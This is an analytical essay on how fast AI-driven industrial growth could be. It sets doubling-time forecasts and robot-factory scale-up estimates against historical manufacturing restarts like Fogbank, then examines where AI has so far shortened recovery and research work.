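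The tables also average over thousands of products. The model treats all electronic components as interchangeable, but Raytheon could not fill its Stinger order because it lacked particular ones. The tables include what firms spent complying with regulations, but they do not show how long the firms waited for permits.

Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). A reader who reposted the interview thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood".

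Davidson and Hadshar also say little about know-how, which they expect AI to supply in abundance. On supply chains, they warn that one type of machine or infrastructure could hold back growth if it improves more slowly than the rest. They doubt that raw materials will run short for long, because past shortages led to substitutes and better mining. On regulation, they note that people may choose not to automate everything.

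### From one doubling to ten

If output doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up, because the growth rate should double when robots become twice as easy to make.

Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how soon that would happen. By one measure, costs in the economy as a whole halve after three doublings of cumulative production, which is close to Wright's 80 per cent curve for aircraft. Figures for particular industries range from one doubling to ten, apart from computer chips, which improve much faster. For robots they choose a range of one to five doublings, though they have no trustworthy data on robots.

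As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. This is roughly what happens if the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The total time for ten doublings is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.5 years

| Assumption | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes a year | 10 years |
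| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 4.5 years |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than six months | 6 years |
| Each takes 20% less time, after a single delay of eight years | 12.5 years |

The formula cannot hold for long, since it implies infinite output after five years. The last two rows show two ways that missing know-how could slow growth. A single delay as long as the Fogbank recovery would postpone everything by eight years but would not slow later growth. If each new generation of machines needed its own period of testing and learning, doubling times would stop getting shorter.

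Davidson and Hadshar suggest that in the third stage, nanotechnology, doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They base this on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, but not how many years it would take to develop machines that match them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to need very little of today's industry, because it could find much faster ways of making things. If they are right, the doubling time of ordinary factories hardly matters. Their view depends on how much a very capable AI could work out without physical trials. Past restarts cannot settle this question, because people did the thinking in all of them.

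### How fast the factories could go up

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in more detail how the factories are built. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where they waive red tape. A superintelligent AI plans production there and instructs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones are making a million robots a month.

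The scenario compares this with the conversion of car plants in the Second World War. It also estimates that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in under a year. The weight comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the factory does not make its own presses and welding robots, and it buys its steel and chips from other industries.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from existing factories and suppliers, and assume that humans stay in charge and robots do not yet help build robots. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

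*AI 2027*'s figure of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 would exceed even the higher range and come two years earlier, although it covers robots of various kinds. The Chinese company UBTech has opened a plant designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android*. Producing a million a month would take 1,200 plants of that size.

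Denain and Rivière find that the first constraint is the time needed to build factories. If cost doesn't matter, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, but two years or more is typical in the West. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. The next constraint is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. For two of the main types, current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to expand, since the parts need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips.

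In 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and limit robot production. Even with these limits, world output in its economic model grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks humanoid robots are the wrong machines for mass production. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* describes a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one movement. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces a thousand times as much for the same money. Designing so many specialized devices is expensive, but Drexler expects AI to make it cheap. AI could also design each machine to suit the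 tools available for making it.

This approach could avoid some problems of lost skill, as the F-1B's designers avoided them by replacing hand-welded pieces with a few large ones. But in a long chain of devices, each one must be very reliable. If each of 1,000 devices works 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and any failure stops the line, the line runs only 37 per cent of the time. Ford also relied on specialised equipment at Willow Run, and took a long time to get every detail working.

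### Slower forecasts

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a recorded discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Even this slower forecast is shorter than it used to be. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil once expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth.

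Their main disagreement is about software, particularly how far AI can improve itself with a fixed amount of computing power. This affects when an industrial explosion might start, but has little bearing on how fast factories would be built afterwards.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring change slowly even after the technology works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful inventions take decades to spread because organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around them.

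Binder replies that adding AI workers would be more like hiring skilled employees than adopting a new kind of machine. Binder also thinks a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The example of electric motors is a better guide to existing firms than to new ones, because a company building its first factory has no old layout to change. Such a company would still have to find suppliers and learn to run the plant.

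The economists Jones and Tonetti use a model in which the weakest links limit total output, so automating most tasks does not help much if production still needs a few that machines cannot do. Binder answers that workers who lose their jobs to machines could take over those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

That calculation assumes that one worker can replace another. When the specialists in preventing nuclear accidents resigned from Los Alamos, other staff could not simply take over, and most of the plutonium work stopped for years. A task that takes a very small share of working time can still hold up a whole plant if few people know how to do it.

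### The argument from slow restarts

The history of restarts suggests an objection to all the fast forecasts. NNSA had a pilot plant, some records and government money, and still needed about eight years to make Fogbank again. Los Alamos took about eleven years to produce an acceptable pit. In both cases people knew the product could be made, because the country had made it before. A newcomer building an industry that has never existed would not even know whether its product could be made, so it should take longer.

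More intelligence would not remove this problem. The impurity that mattered was not in the Fogbank records, so even a perfect reader could not have found it there. Someone had to make faulty batches and investigate them. An industrial explosion would involve thousands of new processes, and a hidden problem in one could delay all those that depend on it.

The objection is right that some well-funded organisations needed many years to rebuild lost capabilities. But these cases are probably not typical, and missing knowledge explains only part of the time they took. For Fogbank, it accounts for perhaps one to two of the eight years.

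There is also some evidence that first attempts take longer than restarts. In the aircraft programmes that Birkler and colleagues studied, the original programme took roughly one and a half times as long as the restart. That difference is far too small to turn a quick project into one that takes decades.

### What a newcomer could do differently

A newcomer would not have to match an old specification. NNSA had to make a material that behaved exactly like the original, whereas the Impossible Project could sell a different and worse film after 17 months. Someone designing a new robot could choose parts that factories already make. Designers have less freedom when a product has to fit into something that already exists, as the Stinger's new circuit cards did. A new design also needs its own tests, and the Orion heat shield shows how long it can take to fix a problem that the tests missed.

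AI could also run many trials at once. Suppose a trial takes three months and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Running trials one after another would take 30 months on average to produce a success, but ten trials run at once would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one within three months. The wartime rubber programme benefited from pursuing two methods at once, because plants that made butadiene from alcohol were ready before those that used petroleum.

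The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and there is enough equipment for all of them. NASA's heat-shield tests missed the cracking problem because they used the wrong heating rates, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. Equipment could also be scarce. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect a shortage of physical infrastructure for experiments to delay some technologies until the industrial explosion has begun.

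AI does not retire, and a company could run copies of the same system in every plant. That would protect an industry against the kind of loss Britain suffered when its submarine designers left. It could also help knowledge spread, much as the second shift at the car plant learned from the first.

But the knowledge would still have to be acquired at the first plant, and the AI could keep only what people or sensors had recorded. Cheap sensors would add to that record, and an AI could search years of readings for a cause nobody suspected at the time.

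A newcomer might also face fewer rules. Most of the slowest cases involved nuclear materials or submarines, and robot factories would not normally need such strict safety controls. Binder expects competition to weaken the remaining rules, because a state or country that banned the factories would see its neighbours grow rich. Binder may be right about permits, but even an unregulated manufacturer has to find out whether its gears last, and a country with few rules may also have few suppliers and experienced builders.

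### Copying an industry and inventing one

The main answer to these replies is that a new product has no working example or proven process to copy. All four quick programmes had something to copy, but the engineers who developed the original F-1 had to find out how to stop it exploding by trial and error.

The objection from lost know-how is weak when applied to the first few doublings. Davidson and Hadshar base their initial estimate on current physical technology, and Binder assumes no new technology. The motors, gears and solar panels needed for this growth are made in factories that are running now, and an AI could watch and question their experienced staff. Cases where the plant had closed and the staff had left are therefore weak evidence about this kind of expansion.

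The wartime programmes are a better guide, and they partly support both sides. American output of synthetic rubber rose almost fifty-fold between 1942 and 1943, so a young industry can do far more than double in a year. But the rubber industry could draw on the oil, steel and labour of a much larger economy. The first units of the quick programmes took 14 to 22 months, and volume production took years. Doubling a whole economy in a year would require similar efforts in many industries at once, all competing for the same machines and builders.

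The objection is much stronger against the later acceleration. Ten doublings at one a year could, in principle, come from making more of what factories already make. But on the path that takes four and a half years, the last doubling takes only seven weeks, while even a fast Chinese project now needs six to nine months to build one factory. Growth at that speed would therefore depend on machines and construction methods that nobody has yet built or tested. Their developers would have to find the hidden faults while the whole economy was doubling every few months.

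## What AI has sped up so far, and which parts of a recovery it could shorten

In October 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked out how the US National Security Agency (NSA) had generated the "seeds" for a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical tools for digital signatures. A seed is a 20-byte number that fixes part of a curve's definition. The NSA generated these seeds in 1997 and 1998, and the people who had used the method no longer remembered it. The agency supplied the seeds for a federal standard adopted in 2000 but never explained where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

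Claude took less than half an hour, whereas most of the recoveries described so far took years. The difference comes largely from how long it takes to check whether an answer is right.

### Puzzles with an exact answer

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. By the best-known earlier account, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgot the wording. Other people had tried to guess that sentence. The Anthropic employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention this theory.

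This answer was easy to check because a correct theory has to reproduce every digit of the published seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so a computer can try every possible starting time. Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he describes writing a separate program that confirmed the result less than two days after Anthropic's team claimed the reward.

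A sincere recollection sent the search in the wrong direction, even though retired staff are often the best source on an old process. As with the archaeologists' stone tools, the recovered method matches the surviving products but doesn't capture everything the makers did. It yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half.

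A much larger job shows the same advantage. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) reports that the original was 535,496 lines long and that the move took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but nobody did the job by hand for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

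Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating one language into the other, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new code and at least two others looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. Claude then fixed errors until the new program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on one type of computer. The tests were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on both versions. Claude could use each failure to find something to fix, and trying again took only computer time.

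Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the debugging version worked, but the version for users skipped a necessary step. NASA had a similar problem with Orion's heat shield, because the heating rates in ground tests differed from those in flight.

Few factories have anything like Bun's tests for a product they stopped making decades ago. They may have a specification, but staff can only find out whether a new batch meets it by making the batch.

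### When the test is physical

Scientists who use AI report that the bottleneck in their research has moved towards physical experiments and validation. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists from the United States and Britain with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of specialised AI models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

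Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44 per cent of survey respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted to a later stage of research in the past two years. The backlog of untested ideas had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter. These figures reflect respondents' impressions rather than measured output, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google, which sells Gemini, ran much of the study, but it has no obvious reason to invent a finding that AI leaves a bottleneck in the laboratory.

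Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking. OpenAI's own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found something similar when it analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. They followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. After a long closure, a plant may have very few people left who can do that checking.

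Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) tries to estimate how much physical work limits the gains. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's economic model gives these increases in scientific output:

| Assumption | Mostly computational fields | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely adopted | About 2 times | 1.4 times in chemistry |
| AI does everything except physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

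Anthropic sells the AI in question, and these results come from a model; nobody has yet observed them. The difference between the columns is more believable than the numbers themselves. Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. If everything else took no time, they could do 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much, so the model must allow for some further gain. Even with that gain, physical work keeps the increase far below that of a field with almost none.

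Protein design shows how AI can still save a great deal of laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, as UA.News reported. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds:

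1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A search that needs only 20 candidates is practical if the laboratory can make and test them together, but it would take 20 months if each candidate needed its own month in a pilot plant. Binding is also only the first thing a useful protein has to do, just as making a good test sample is only the first step toward a working production line.

Laboratories have begun to automate the tests too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next experiment and automated equipment carries it out. In one such laboratory, a team led by Sargent looked for a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), the search took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. The equipment could test 30 catalysts in two hours, and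 human experts could correct the software's reasoning as it learned.

Finding the right conditions for an old process at a plant involves a similar search, so this twelvefold gain is encouraging. But the 60 weeks is an estimate of how long conventional work would have taken. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns against combining results from different automated laboratories into a single speed-up, because they use different baselines. A catalyst that works in a small test also may not work in a factory.

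Most of these laboratories can only run the procedures their builders had in mind. Bai, Zhao and colleagues call this inflexibility the bottleneck in *Self-Building Labs* (2026). Their system designs and configures equipment for a given scientific goal, and they have shown it working with single workstations and with several robots together. This flexibility would be valuable in a restart, because engineers looking for a fault do not know in advance which experiments they will need.

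Running a laboratory unattended is harder. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes fault recovery in automated laboratories as still immature, and warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. A wrong command can also damage equipment or waste scarce materials, whereas Sumner could delete bad code. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that real laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

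### Old records and the weapons plants

American weapons laboratories are already using AI to recover old knowledge, mainly by making records easier to find. Los Alamos holds eight decades of documents, including papers from Rocky Flats, the old pit plant. The lab describes a search tool called Terrier that covers more than two million of them. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the whole collection.

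Terrier's builders first interviewed weapons experts and mapped how the important terms relate to one another. Software then had to read each document and connect it to the map, but older scanning tools often misread the pages, so many documents ended up in the wrong place. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better tools and used language models to write summaries and pick out keywords, which experts can review. A researcher can now ask a question in ordinary language, and Terrier returns results from the documents themselves instead of composing a general answer, so the researcher can check the source. Security clearances and each person's need to know still limit access.

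This is a gain, because nobody would have spent 2,000 years on indexing. AI search might also have helped with Fogbank. If any surviving document mentioned the original makers' production failures, a good search might have found it early, though search cannot find information that nobody recorded.

Rocky Flats left much better records. The head of the Los Alamos division that looks after them says the plant's teams documented every process in detail, which helps today's staff make better decisions. Even so, Los Alamos needed about eleven years to produce its first accepted pits, which shows that good records are not enough for a quick restart. Buildings, funding and safety rules accounted for some of that time, so it is unclear from this case how much the records helped.

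People also still have to read them. Kim Budil, who directs the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told an online forum that designers there were studying the original Rocky Flats build books to learn the "secret recipe". MacInnes reports in *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* that Budil and Eric Wollerman, who runs the company operating the Kansas City parts plant, hope that AI, advanced manufacturing and digital records will make rebuilding faster and cheaper than it would have been in the Cold War. The Kansas City plant was designed for at most two production lines and now supports eight modernisation programmes, so its managers have good reason to look for such savings. Neither the speed nor the saving has been measured yet.

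Budil also wants each part to have a "digital twin", a complete record of how workers made, inspected and certified it. AI would help decide whether the part was good enough to use. These records would mainly help the next restart, and they would cover only the properties that the sensors had measured.

Budil acknowledged, when asked, that better computer models might make future designers overconfident, and said that "Mother Nature always gets a vote". Some weapons designers became overconfident during the testing pause that began in 1958. An AI that explained its predictions fluently could make the problem worse if nobody was running tests.

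### From the first fault to the first customer

Once production trials begin, AI would probably help most by reducing the number of experiments needed to find a fault. Suppose a batch fails for one of 20 equally likely reasons, each of which takes two weeks to test. Engineers testing them in random order would take 21 weeks on average to find the cause. If an AI could correctly narrow the list to five, the average would fall to six weeks, even if the AI couldn't tell which of the five was responsible.

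The catalyst search and Bun's repairs show that AI can speed up this kind of work when tests are quick. It is less certain that AI could have found the Fogbank impurity. The impurity was not in the specification, but a model with broad knowledge of chemistry might well have suggested checking for differences between the old and new inputs. To follow up the suggestion, engineers would still have needed samples or measurements of the old inputs, or new batches made with deliberately changed inputs.

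Training also combines mental and physical work. AI could answer a new worker's questions at any hour, and with a camera it might notice a skipped step. It could also keep recordings of experienced staff available after they had left, which would have helped Raytheon, whose Stinger instructors were in their seventies. The worker would still need to practise. A plant also cannot train people on equipment that has not arrived, so NNSA is building a separate training centre for its Savannah River staff.

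AI could search catalogues for replacements for missing parts and work out what else would have to change. But if nobody makes a part, a supplier has to set up production, which is itself a small industrial restart. AI could also rewrite the old software that runs a machine or a test bench. Bun's port suggests that this might take days instead of months if there is a good set of tests or a working machine to compare with.

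Construction includes a lot of office work that AI might shorten. The Savannah River pit plant has been short of design engineers, and AI might do some of their drawing and calculation. It could also redo the building's layout each time a glovebox changed. It would be less help to the manufacturers who have to make hundreds of gloveboxes, or to the electricians at Los Alamos who have to work in the same rooms as the staff making pits.

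Licensing is partly reading and writing, and an AI could draft a safety case or check it for contradictions within hours. The rest of the time goes into deciding whether a risk is acceptable and who has the authority to accept it. In the dispute over safety rules at the Fogbank plant, an AI might have spotted the ambiguity before construction began, but someone with authority would still have had to settle it.

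Qualification will probably be slower to change. AI can help choose the most informative tests and analyse the results, but customers still want to see the product pass them. MP's magnets needed about a year to qualify. A test that runs a motor hot for 1,000 hours takes six weeks. AI could help persuade the customer to accept a shorter test, but the evidence would have to come from physical tests. Orion's heat shield showed the risk of trusting a model outside the conditions it was tested in.

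AI can do least about a lack of demand. It could not have given Rocketdyne an order for new F-1 engines. It could help a company like Molycorp survive low prices by cutting its costs, and a rapid expansion of robot factories would create a large market for magnets. But neither would guarantee investors a price for ten years, as the Defense Department did for MP.

### How much time Fogbank could have saved

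Saving time on one task shortens a project only if the task lies on the critical path. Suppose the imaginary foundry needs 12 months to get its emissions permit and 4 months to make new patterns. It can do both at once, but must then spend 6 months on qualification, so reopening takes 12 + 6 = 18 months. An AI that halved the time for making patterns would save no time overall, because the foundry would still be waiting for its permit. If the permit took only 2 months, the patterns would become the slower task and reopening would take 4 + 6 = 10 months.

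For tasks that all lie on the critical path, the new recovery time is:

T new = T old × (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the share of the recovery time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Recovering Fogbank took about eight years, including roughly one year between the discovery of the faulty batches in March 2007 and good production in spring 2008. If AI had sped up only that year, p would be about 1/8, and the recovery would still have taken about seven years even if s were infinite.

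The figures below use the same public dates to illustrate the effects of other possible changes. They are not forecasts, and the last four rows depend on assumptions about what might have happened.

| Change | Good production | Years from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spring 2008 | About 8 |
| Engineers diagnose the fault at once in March 2007 | Spring 2007 | About 7 |
| The plant opens on time, in March 2005 | Spring 2007 | About 7 |
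| The plant opens on time and engineers diagnose the fault at once | Spring 2006 | About 6 |
| Engineers find the fault in the pilot plant, and the new plant still opens late | Autumn 2006 | About 6.5 |
| Engineers find the fault in the pilot plant, and the new plant opens on time | Autumn 2005 | About 5.5 |
| Robots finish an approved plant in two years, and the trials take as long as they did | 2004 | About 4 |
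| Robots finish an approved plant in two years, and engineers diagnose the fault at once | 2003 | About 3 |

At best, AI could have diagnosed the failure instantly in 2007. This best case assumes that good batches would have followed almost immediately, although staff would have had to make and test them. The diagnosis would still have been useful, because Fogbank would have been ready before the September 2007 deadline for the first warhead.

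Finding the fault earlier would have saved more time. Experiments in the pilot plant did not delay the project, because NNSA was still waiting for the new plant. An AI might have designed better trials or pointed out that cleaner inputs were a risk. Even if the pilot work had gone perfectly, the new plant would still have needed trial production, for which the table allows six months. The saving also depends on whether the pilot plant's inputs were similar enough to reveal the problem, which the public accounts do not establish. NNSA also could not afford some trials, and good advice from an AI would not have changed that.

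The plant needed better scheduling more than better chemistry to open on time. An AI with data from many earlier projects might have shown NNSA that its schedule had no room for delay, but NNSA would still have had to act on that information.

The alternate material could have saved the most time, but there is no good way to estimate when it would have been ready. If AI had produced the better computer models NNSA had by 2007 in 2000, the agency might not have needed to remake Fogbank. NNSA would still have had to make the substitute and persuade the Navy to accept a material with no record in nuclear tests.

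Robots change the estimate because the plant accounts for about six of the eight years. The two years allowed for building it is an arbitrary figure, though a fast Chinese project now builds an ordinary factory in six to nine months. NNSA might also have cut the time without robots if it had needed the warhead sooner. The table leaves the trials at their actual length because the public dates don't show how much of that time staff spent working rather than waiting for results. Robots that worked through the night could shorten only the working time.

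The dispute over the safety rules accounts for part of the year's delay in opening the plant, and waiving the rules would have avoided it. But waiving them might have caused delays later, because a serious safety breach can stop work for years, as it did at Los Alamos. Robots could make some rules unnecessary by keeping people away from the hazards, but they would not protect the plant or its neighbours.

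Faster construction would also make diagnosis more important. The year lost to a hidden fault was an eighth of the actual recovery, but would be a quarter of a four-year recovery. If robots could build the plant in six months, the two years of trials would make up most of the remaining recovery time.
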